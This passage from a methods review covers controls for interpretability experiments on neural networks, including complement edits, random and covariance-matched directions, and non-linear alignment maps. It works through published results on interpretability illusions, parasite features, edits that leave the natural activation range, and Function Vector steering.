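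| Activity from the wrong sample | Real activity | Which part of the right sample's content matters |
| Untrained network | Architecture, data and method | Whether the method found the trained network's own variable |

With *P* as the projection onto the tested subspace, the complement edit is

*h*′ = *r* + (*I* − *P*)(*d* − *r*)

The complement edit copies everything from the donor except the supposed state. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it moves the recipient by 4.8, while the interchange moves it by only 1.4. The complement edit is usually larger, so if it doesn't change the answer, the subspace probably matters. If it does change the answer, the network may hold a second copy of the state, or the donor's finished answer may lie outside the subspace.

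A search such as DAS picks directions for their effect on the output, so these directions can outperform random directions even if the search has found no state. Repeating the search on permuted labels, as in Mazaheri's baseline for probes, gives the control the same advantage.

### Why a random direction is a weak opponent

A random unit vector in *n* dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√*n* along any fixed direction. In the 3,584-dimensional residual stream that Shih and colleagues edited, that is about 0.017. An edit of length 10 along the state's direction moves the state by 10, while a random edit of the same length moves it by about 0.17. Even the best of 100 random edits would typically move it by only about 0.4 in the intended direction.

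A random edit also mostly misses the other directions that later layers respond to. If the network were sensitive to 50 directions, only about 12 percent of a random edit's length would lie along them. A larger effect than random edits therefore shows that the tested direction affects the network, but not that it carries the state.

Another weakness of a random subspace of equal rank is that an interchange in it moves the recipient very little. On average, a random 16-dimensional subspace of a 3,584-dimensional space contains 16/3,584 of the squared distance between donor and recipient, or about 7 percent of the distance itself. If the two activations are 10 apart, the interchange moves the recipient by only about 0.7. An interchange in a fitted subspace may move it several times as far, so a researcher who matches the rank should also match the distance moved or report both distances.

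Directions that match the natural covariance of the activations are a stricter control than uniformly random ones. Suppose activity varies equally along 100 of the 3,584 directions and hardly at all along the rest. A random direction has about 17 percent of its length within those 100 directions, while the difference between two ordinary activations lies almost entirely within them. A researcher can build this control by taking pairs of runs that have the same value of the state and scaling the difference between their activations to the length of the edit.

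### Translated activity from another model

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, used several of these controls on one edit. They tested whether a small language model could pass an intermediate result to a larger one through its activations. They trained a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M, then inserted the translated activations into the larger model as it answered questions that take several steps of reasoning. The map fitted well, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 between translated and real activations.

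The table shows the share of outputs that contained the correct answer as a whole word or phrase. Each condition used 396 questions, except the wrong-question condition, which used 383.

| Activity inserted into the larger model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.84 |
| Its own activity | 8.84 |
| Translated activity, added at low strength | 9.26 |
| Translated activity, as a replacement | 0.25 |
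| The same, scaled to the normal length | 0.76 |
| Translated activity from the wrong question | 0.52 |
| Random vector of the normal length | 0.00 |
| Zeros | 0.25 |

The self-injection result rules out a fault in the code that inserts activity. The random-vector result rules out the possibility that any vector of the right length would have the same effect. The wrong-question condition tests whether translated activity has an effect that doesn't depend on the question.

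The results don't support Zhang and Xin's conclusion from this last condition that the match between activity and question carries the remaining signal. The scaled replacement gave about three correct answers per run and the wrong-question replacement about two. Both are close to zero, and shuffled pairings can help explain an effect only when there is one.

The translated vectors had an average length of about 0.85, compared with about 68.7 for the model's own activations, but correcting the length did almost nothing to fix the failure. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.97, two vectors of length 68.7 are about 17 apart, which may be enough to erase what distinguishes one question from another.

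The experiment has no positive control. When the smaller model sent a written message instead, the result was 8.33 percent, no better than when it sent nothing. The larger model also had the full question in its own prompt, so it is unclear whether any message from the smaller one could have helped.

### Rotating an activation towards noise

A random vector differs from the original activation in almost every respect. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) also tested vectors that differ from it less. The model solved school maths problems step by step in the donor runs and had to answer at once in the recipient runs. They replaced the activation at the recipient's last prompt token with the activation of a single token from the written solution, at the same layer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 percent of the problems with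 written steps and 8.7 percent without. For 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one of the many possible replacements led to the correct answer.

For the control, they rotated the donor's activation *h* towards a random direction *û* orthogonal to it, keeping its length fixed:

*h̃* = ‖*h*‖(*αĥ* + √(1 − *α*²) *û*)

Here *ĥ* is *h* scaled to length 1, and *α* is the cosine between the rotated and original activations.

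| Cosine with the original (*α*) | Still correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100.0 |
| 0.75 | 82.5 |
| 0.50 | 67.0 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 |
| 0.00 | 20.7 |

At a cosine of 0.50, three quarters of the squared length is noise, but two thirds of the replacements work. The noise is spread thinly over thousands of directions, while the original component keeps half its length. Testing only the fully random vector would not have shown how much distortion a replacement can contain and still work.

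The 100 percent rate was guaranteed because Mehrafarin and colleagues retested only replacements that had already worked, about 65,000 of them from 100 problems, and the model's decoding involved no randomness. This selection could produce much of the fall. If every vector, real or random, gave the right answer a fifth of the time, retesting the successes with fresh random vectors would also take the rate from 100 to 20 percent.

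They left out the unsuccessful replacements because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. A fair comparison would include those cases and test real and random vectors at all the same places. Across all replacements, real activations succeeded 18.2 percent of the time at the worst layer and 32.7 percent at the best. These rates are not directly comparable with the 20.7 percent, which probably comes from easier problems, but they suggest that the advantage of real activations is far smaller than the drop from 100 percent.

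The control also doesn't establish what information the activation carries. The edited model was right 62.5 percent of the time when it wrote out a full solution, but only 10.8 percent of the time when it gave just a final answer, little more than without an edit. Many replacements may therefore have caused the model to write out its reasoning, after which it solved the problem itself. Rotation destroys any signal to write out the reasoning along with any problem-specific content. A control that used activations from the written solution to a different problem would keep the signal and replace the content.

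### The same total, spread over different neurons

A control can also change which neurons receive a signal while keeping almost everything else about the signal the same. *History-bearing thalamocortical signals reconstruct and redirect later decisions in a circuit model* (Zhao and Ji, 2026) uses this kind of control in nine recurrent networks that model part of the brain. Each network has 400 units for an area of the cortex, 30 for one part of the thalamus, and 70 for another part, the pulvinar, which sends signals to the cortex. The task is to identify which of two kinds of tone is more common in a sound. When the two are equally common, the right answer depends on the preceding sounds, so the network has to retain information about them.

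Zhao and Ji ran each network on pairs of opposite histories and recorded the current from the pulvinar to the cortex. They then replaced the current in new runs with a recording from the same history, a recording from the opposite one, or the average of the two. They measured the effect of history as

*H* = (*m*₊ − *m*₋)/2

where *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average outputs after the two histories. Without an edit, *H* was between 0.51 and 0.65. Replaying the opposite history for one second reversed it in all nine networks, to between −0.64 and −0.38. In some runs, the researchers first set both networks of a pair to the same average state. Replaying each network's own history then restored a positive *H*, while the average current kept the two runs identical. The current therefore contains enough information to rebuild the history.

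To find out which property of the current matters, they first separately swapped its average strength and its pattern across neurons between opposite histories. Both contributed, and which had the larger effect varied between networks. Later, they found the single direction that best described the difference between opposite histories and compared it with 16 random directions per network. The random directions were all orthogonal to the history direction before adjustment and were scaled to produce differences of equal length. The history direction gave an *H* of 0.50 to 0.69. For the random directions, the average absolute value of *H* was between 0.02 and 0.35, depending on the network, and only 3 of the 144 matched the history direction. The higher averages may partly reflect the model's requirement that these currents not be negative, because enforcing that limit can turn a random direction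 away from its original axis.

A random direction also changes the total current reaching the excitatory neurons and the inhibitory neurons, so the next control kept those totals fixed. Zhao and Ji took three neurons of the same type at a time and rotated their part of the difference between the two histories around the direction (1, 1, 1). This preserves the sum of the three values and the sum of their squares, which they call energy. For example, half a turn changes (3, 0, 0) to (−1, 2, 2), and both have a sum of 3 and an energy of 9. The average current of the two histories stayed the same.

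The networks also judged a clear sound played between the replay and the balanced sound, and this judgement served as an off-target behaviour. In three networks, redistributing the current reduced *H* by 0.51, 0.29 and 0.24 and left the judgement of the clear sound intact, so the effect in those networks depends on which neurons receive the current. In a fourth, *H* fell by 0.56, but the network also reached a firm decision about the clear sound less often, so the effect was less specific.

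The redistribution reduced *H* little or not at all in the other five networks. In one of them, it changed the pattern by 90 percent of its original length but reduced *H* by only 0.073. The nine networks perform the same task but differ in whether the fine arrangement matters, so a result from one would not have reliably predicted the results for the rest.

Some of the redistributed currents might never occur in the intact network, because the pulvinar has only 70 units with limited firing rates. When Zhao and Ji allowed only patterns that those units could produce, the largest selective loss was 0.044, in the same network that had lost 0.51. The loss may have been smaller because the permitted changes were smaller, but the first result alone would exaggerate how much ordinary variation in the signal affects the choice.

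They also showed that the effect of removing dimensions can be confused with the effect of shrinking the signal. Keeping only the history direction lowered accuracy on the clear sound to 84.4 percent in one network and 97.9 percent in another. Scaling the remaining signal up to the original length restored both to 100 percent, so the loss came from the weaker signal rather than the missing dimensions.

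### Randomising the state or everything else

The complement control is most useful when run in both directions. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to navigate mazes while seeing only the nine squares around them. A network attempts the same maze repeatedly and keeps its hidden state between attempts. It typically needs about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. Starting it with the hidden state from a run that has already settled cuts this to about 50.

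They looked for the part of this state that matters with canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, here one in the hidden states and one in a description of the routes, that correlate as strongly as possible. They then randomised either the best-correlated dimensions or all the others:

| Starting state | Most common number of steps |
|---|---|
| No memory | about 250 |
| Full state from a settled run | about 50 |
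| Top dimensions kept, all others randomised | about 50 |
| Top dimensions randomised, all others kept | about 250 |

Randomising most of the state had no visible effect, while randomising a small part removed the whole benefit, so general damage is unlikely to explain the loss. The network also still found the goal, returning to its ordinary searching time, whereas a broken network might have failed to find it.

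These figures are the peaks of histograms, and a peak can stay in place while more runs fail. The experiment also doesn't show whether the dimensions carry the route through this particular maze or a general signal that the search is over. Substituting the settled state from a different maze would distinguish the two, because only the general signal would transfer.

### Untrained networks and flexible maps

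An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but has learned nothing, so a method that finds a task variable there cannot be detecting the result of training. For this comparison, the untrained network must process the same inputs. Li, Wu and colleagues checked their correlations with the routes against what they describe as an untrained network, but they generated a separate random state for each step and adjusted it to produce the right action. The correlations fell sharply after three dimensions, whereas in the trained network they stayed above 0.7 for ten. A real untrained recurrent network would be a stricter control than unconnected random states, because it would carry traces of its earlier inputs from step to step.

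The most serious challenge from untrained networks is to interchange interventions. The rotation that exposes the variable in DAS is an alignment map, an invertible function that converts activations into new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task.

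If every prompt produces a different activation, a flexible map can convert each activation into two sets of coordinates, each of which identifies the prompt. An interchange takes the first set from the donor and the second from the recipient. No unedited run produces that combination, so the map can work as a lookup table for pairs of prompts, converting each combination back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

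The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. It must already solve the task, because the map does not affect a run without an edit. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions can fail in real networks.

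Their experiments include networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. The task was to judge whether two pairs of objects match, the same one Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce DAS. With linear maps, the expected variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With flexible non-linear maps, the scores were almost perfect in every layer, so they no longer appeared to indicate where the variables were. The most flexible map also reached an IIA above 80 percent on an untrained network, where guessing gives about 50 percent.

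They then tested language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has a single variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

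### Replies and the position of linear methods

One reply is that a lookup table should fail on new prompts. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in one case, where the map scored low when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences. Testing on new content therefore exposes some false matches, but it isn't conclusive, because their maps did generalise to unseen examples when the training and test sets were more alike.

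Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100 percent only at the end of training, as it should if the method detects something the model has learned. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have supplied part of the solution.

The restriction also assumes that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use such representations. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point for language models, but in other networks a low linear score could mean that the variable is stored non-linearly.

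Linear maps can still produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. One extra neuron encodes whether the subject is a man or a woman, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Yet a linear edit can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is this unused gender signal, −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. The second controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. The recipient "the man" is at (−3, −1) and the donor "the woman" is at (3, −1). Both subjects are singular, so both runs produce "is". An interchange along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the recipient by (3, 3):

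(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The second coordinate is now positive, and the network outputs "are". The edit used the difference in gender to move the state along the direction for number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They report that DAS finds such features in real language models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations.

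Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount an earlier dispute over a similar case. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that a subspace edit can work through a direction that is inactive in ordinary runs, and Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that using such a direction is not in itself a fault. This reply is weaker for parasite features, because both directions are active in ordinary runs and the edit creates a link between them that the network does not have.

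Random directions would not expose this false match, because they would neither separate men from women nor change the verb. Comparing the edit with a natural change would expose it, because going from "the man" to "the woman" changes the activation by (6, 0), leaving the verb's coordinate unchanged, while the edit moved it by (3, 3). A researcher can also run the same search for a rule that the network clearly doesn't follow, such as "are" after every woman, and report that score beside the main one. If the two scores are close, the main score is weak evidence that the network uses the proposed variable.

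## Edits that push a network outside its natural range

An interchange combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination in an ordinary run. The edited activation then lies outside the natural range, the set of internal activities that ordinary inputs produce. Later layers still process it, and the output may match the prediction through a pathway that plays no part in ordinary runs. The parasite features just described link two directions that both vary in ordinary runs, but a subspace edit can also work through a direction that is normally inactive.

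### A disconnected coordinate and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this effect an interpretability illusion. It requires two coordinates. The first tracks the variable but does not affect the output. The second can change the output but never varies in ordinary runs, so they call it dormant.

Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for one value of the variable and 1 for the other, while the second is always 0. The recipient is at (−1, 0) and the donor at (1, 0). An interchange along the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the recipient by √2 in that direction:

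(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The edit activates the dormant coordinate, and the output changes as if the network had used the new value. Replacing only the first coordinate gives (1, 0), which has no effect because the output doesn't depend on that coordinate. Replacing only the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Replacing both, which copies the donor's whole activation, also has no effect. An edit along one direction can therefore change the output even when copying the whole activation at the same location does not.

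A search that rewards changes in the output tends to find such mixtures. If the direction makes an angle *α* with the disconnected coordinate, the edit moves the dormant coordinate by the natural difference times cos *α* sin *α*. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the natural difference.

Makelov and colleagues also built a network with three hidden units that copies its input *x* to its output. The units hold (*x*, 0, *x*) and have output weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output normally comes from the third unit. With a recipient input of 1 and a donor input of 5, an interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's value, although the third unit still holds 1.

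### The evidence in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the "Mary and John" task. According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use this record to find the other name and copy it. The perceptron in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the earlier work found no significant contribution from it.

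They used DAS to find one direction for the name's position among this perceptron's 3,072 hidden neurons. The perceptron's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space cannot affect anything later. They split the direction into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and a connected part. For comparison, they also split a DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Later components together read every direction of the stream, so here "connected" means readable by three of the heads that copy the name.

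The first column of results shows how much the edit reduces the correct name's logit lead, as a percentage of the original lead. A value above 100 percent means the edit reverses the lead on average.

| Edit | Fall in lead (%) | Answers switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, whole activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Perceptron, DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Perceptron, connected part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
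| Perceptron, disconnected part only | 0 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream, connected part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream, disconnected part only | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The perceptron results match the two-coordinate example. The two parts of the direction have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), and most of the effect depends on both. Copying the perceptron's whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part makes little difference. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the perceptron result, because the test sentences used a new template with new names, objects and places.

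Makelov and colleagues then tested whether the effect depends on what the perceptron has learned. They built a perceptron with random weights, matched the size of its output to the original's, and ran DAS on its hidden activations. They kept the real perceptron and added to its output only the change that the edit caused in the random one's output. This reduced the lead even more than editing along the original direction had. The random perceptron has learned nothing about names, so the search succeeds there because the layer sits between the two groups of heads.

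For the same reason, they expect such directions in most perceptrons between two communicating components. The hidden neurons receive the contents of the residual stream, so some direction among them will usually track the variable. The output weights can write in any direction of the stream, including the one that later heads read.

Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, when they searched for directions that change a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Edits along these directions often changed the answer, but edits along the connected part alone did not. The effect may also explain an earlier finding about ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a simple correction to one perceptron's output weights. ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, its correction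 closely resembles an edit along one direction of the activation. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit stopped working. ROME's success in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores the fact.

### The reply and the state of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how a network distributes information. Ordinary activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction for a variable may include some of that variation. Losing the effect when the disconnected part is removed would not then indicate a fault.

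Wu and colleagues support this with the three-unit network, where Makelov and colleagues accept the third unit as the true carrier. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With inputs of 1 and 5, an edit along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that an edit along the connected part raises it only to 1.8, 20 percent of the full increase, so the test would reject the true carrier as well.

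That figure depends on the length of the connected part, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define the edit by the subspace that this part spans, so the vector should first be scaled to length 1. The edit then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Because the network has only one output, the connected part of the "illusory" direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way, and an edit along it also gives 5. Both directions therefore pass the test in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the perceptron's output has 768 dimensions.

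Makelov and colleagues concede that in a rotated set of coordinates for the three-unit network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the direction that carries the value, and the other two become a disconnected and a dormant direction. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the original coordinates. In GPT-2, however, the same rotation would have to mix the perceptron's neurons with the outputs of attention heads. Their case for calling the direction illusory depends on evidence that the perceptron and the attention heads have different functions.

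Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The edit switched only 4.2 percent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a large relative fall in the correct name's lead over the wrong one can be trivial. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. In these experiments, though, the average lead was about 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7 percent is roughly 1.6 logits, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name against the right one by about five.

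Their own results also show that a component can be relevant even if it scores low. They confirmed earlier evidence that heads 6 and 10 in layer 8 are the most important for the name's position, yet DAS scored 0 percent on head 6 alone and less than 20 percent on the two together.

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass that test by producing the donor's answer, without representing anything that applies to other facts.

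Wu and colleagues repeated the search by Makelov and colleagues and got similar results, with an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the perceptron. Both groups conclude that the perceptron carries little or no information about the name's position. They disagree about whether an edit that works there reveals something about the network or misleads the researcher. On the question of what the network does in ordinary runs, the random-weight result supports Makelov and colleagues, because DAS found an effective direction in a perceptron that had no role in those runs.

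Later work has moved from the label to the wider problem of edited activations that differ from natural ones. Grant and colleagues, including Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, treat movement along a dormant direction as one form of this problem.

### Why mixed activations leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) prove that exchanging coordinates between runs will almost always produce some unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1, and two runs have activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1) relative to its centre. Taking the first coordinate from the first run and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre.

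The general proof starts with a set of activations in which exchanging a coordinate's value between two members always produces another member. Exchanging one coordinate at a time can produce any combination of values that the individual coordinates take in the set, so the set must contain every such combination. If the set also has no holes or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other shape without holes or dents, such as a ball or a tilted box, some exchange produces an activation outside the set.

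The theorem guarantees that such pairs exist, not that they are common. It also applies to rotated coordinates, so DAS does not avoid the problem. Some tests create an unnatural combination on purpose. If ordinary passages always pair Swedish with Latin script, changing the language of a Japanese passage to Swedish while leaving its script alone creates a combination that no ordinary passage produces.

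Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods move activations from natural ones. They added mean differences to activations in Llama 3 8B, replaced activations in the same model with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and exchanged subspaces with Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared each set of edited activations with natural activations that carry the intended values, mainly using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

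These measurements do not show that the original studies' conclusions were wrong, because an activation can be far from every natural one and still affect the network only through the pathways that natural activations use.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Some departures have no effect on the next step. If *W* is the next weight matrix and *v* is a change for which *Wv* = 0, then

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* + *Wv* = *Wh*

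and everything computed from the result stays the same. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation *ψ*. A change *v* is in the behavioural null space for a set of activations *X* if *ψ*(*x* + *v*) = *ψ*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*.

Suppose two coordinates rise together, so that natural activations include (1, 1) and (5, 5), and later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate. Replacing the second coordinate of (5, 5) with that of (1, 1) gives (5, 1). The network never produces this pair naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the behaviour does not change. Leaving the natural range is harmless here if the claim is that the second coordinate controls the behaviour through its sign.

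Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change in the null space of *W* doesn't change *Wh* but can alter the individual terms that add up to it, so it could still mislead a researcher studying single neurons. In the two-coordinate example, moving only the disconnected coordinate is harmless, but using its natural variation to set the size of a change in the dormant coordinate is harmful.

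A departure is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that stays silent in ordinary runs but affects the behaviour after the edit. A pathway can also be hidden because two active parts normally cancel. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

and *h*₁ always equals *h*₂, so only the last two coordinates matter. The recipient is (1, 1, 1, 1), with an output of 1, and the donor is (3, 3, −1, −1), with an output of −1. Copying only *h*₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. This is exactly the donor's output, although the coordinates that normally determine it have not changed. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Makelov and colleagues say the same about the possibility that GPT-2's perceptron holds two signals about the name's position that cancel out.

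### A small circuit with a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues' main example has four inputs and three hidden units. Each unit outputs zero if its total is negative, a rule called ReLU:

*u*₁ = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

*u*₂ = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

*u*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The score is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, whose mean is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The edit from B to A adds the difference between these means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

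| Activation | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
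| Mean of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit changes both B cases to A, so it succeeds in both if judged by behaviour alone. In the first case, it works through the third unit, which is inactive in all four natural activations. In the second, it works through the first unit, which natural A activations also use. An average over the two cases would hide this difference.

Grant and colleagues propose a check that moves the edited activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. Both edited cases then land on the mean of A, where every unit is silent and the network no longer outputs A. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. But the last row of the table suggests another explanation. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, and the network does not classify the average of its two A activations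 as A, so the projected edit would fail however the original edit had worked.

An edit can also cause a dormant change, one that appears only in some contexts. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a second layer with three possible answers and a context value *c*:

A = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + 0.5*u*₃, B = 0.25, C = *u*₃ + *c* − 1

The highest value wins, and A wins ties. In the first edited case, *u*₃ is 0.5, so A and B are both 0.25 and C is *c* − 0.5. If *c* is 0, the answer is A, as intended, but if *c* is 1, C is 0.5 and wins. In an unedited run, *u*₃ is 0 and C wins only when *c* is above 1.25. For any *c* between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited network gives an answer that none of the natural activations would produce, and testing only at *c* = 0 would not reveal this.

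### Keeping edits close to natural activity

One remedy is to train the edit to stay near natural activations. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work. For each edited activation *h*′, they collect natural activations with the values that *h*′ is supposed to carry and average them to get a target *h*_CL. The loss is

*L*_CL = ½‖*h*′ − *h*_CL‖² − ½ cos(*h*′, *h*_CL)

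where cos is the cosine between the two vectors. It is smaller when the edited activation is close to the target and points the same way. They add it to the ordinary DAS objective with a weight *ε*:

*L* = *L*_DAS + *εL*_CL

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of *ε* reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. Many subspaces may therefore produce the same behaviour, and the ordinary objective does not favour the one whose edits look most natural.

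Another version applies the loss only within the subspaces for the variables, with no term for the model's behaviour. The test used a small network that sorts artificial activations into ten classes. Two coordinates define the classes and 16 more contain noise. The earth mover's distance along the two class coordinates was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the new loss, while IIA was above 99 percent with both methods.

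When the researchers trained the subspace on some of the classes and tested it on others with different spacing, the new loss gave a higher IIA than ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural activity during training accounted for 73 percent of the variance in IIA on the new classes. This supports measuring the distance even when an edit works on familiar examples. However, the evidence comes from artificial data with only two relevant coordinates.

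The method needs natural examples that have the right combination of values. In the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the existing dataset contained few of them, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more. If two values never occur together, there are no examples to average into a target. Averaging can also produce a poor target, since the average for class A in the ReLU circuit is not classified as A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, and that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

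### Function Vectors and the size of a natural change

The oversized steering vectors in Shih and colleagues' task experiments were Function Vectors, which are widely used. If a Function Vector works by restoring the activation that the model has when it performs a task, then copying in that activation should also work, and so should the vector when scaled to the size of the natural change.

As before, the recipient prompts had shuffled example answers and the donor prompts had correct ones. To build the vector, Shih and colleagues found the attention heads whose outputs most improved performance on shuffled prompts, then averaged those outputs over 45 prompts with correct answers. They tested a Qwen model on changing verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish, using 64 new prompts for each task.

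The effective vectors had a length of 210.80 in Qwen, 77 times the typical natural difference of 2.74, and 20.22 in Llama, 26 times the typical difference of 0.78. The table shows how much each edit raised the target answer's log-probability relative to an alternative answer's, scaled so that 1 is the gain from copying the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
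|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function Vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function Vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The intervention in the first row had to succeed because it includes the last layer, where the activation at the last token determines the answer. Its result measures the whole gap between the two prompts. The second row is more informative because the real activation at the chosen layer closes almost none of that gap, so restoring that activation cannot explain why the vector works.

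The models may still hold a task state at other tokens, across several activations or in later layers. Shih and colleagues also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results may not be typical.

The small effect at natural size looks less surprising given how much shorter the vectors are. If the effect in Qwen grew in proportion to the vector's length, a vector 77 times shorter would have an effect of 0.544/77 ≈ 0.007, which matches the measured value. In Llama, the same calculation predicts about 0.03, compared with a measured 0.017. The shorter vectors may have the same kind of effect as the longer ones, but weaker. Measurements at only two lengths cannot show whether the effect grows steadily or jumps at some length.

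Size alone did not explain the effects. In Llama, four other directions of the same length as the Function Vector had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, so Llama responded selectively to the Function Vector. One of the four was the natural difference between the correct and shuffled prompts, which did not work even when enlarged to that length. In Qwen, three structured directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, all above the Function Vector's 0.544, while a random direction reached 0.175. Two of the three came from the natural difference for the same task, so their success could still reflect that task. The third was the Function Vector for a different task, which is better evidence that Qwen's response was not specific.

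Shih and colleagues next tested whether the vector sets up a state that maintains itself. In two models and four tasks, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already converted the vector into a lasting state, the effect should have remained after the subtraction. Early subtraction removed the task-specific effect, which survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, at depths where the comparison directions also began to change the answer.

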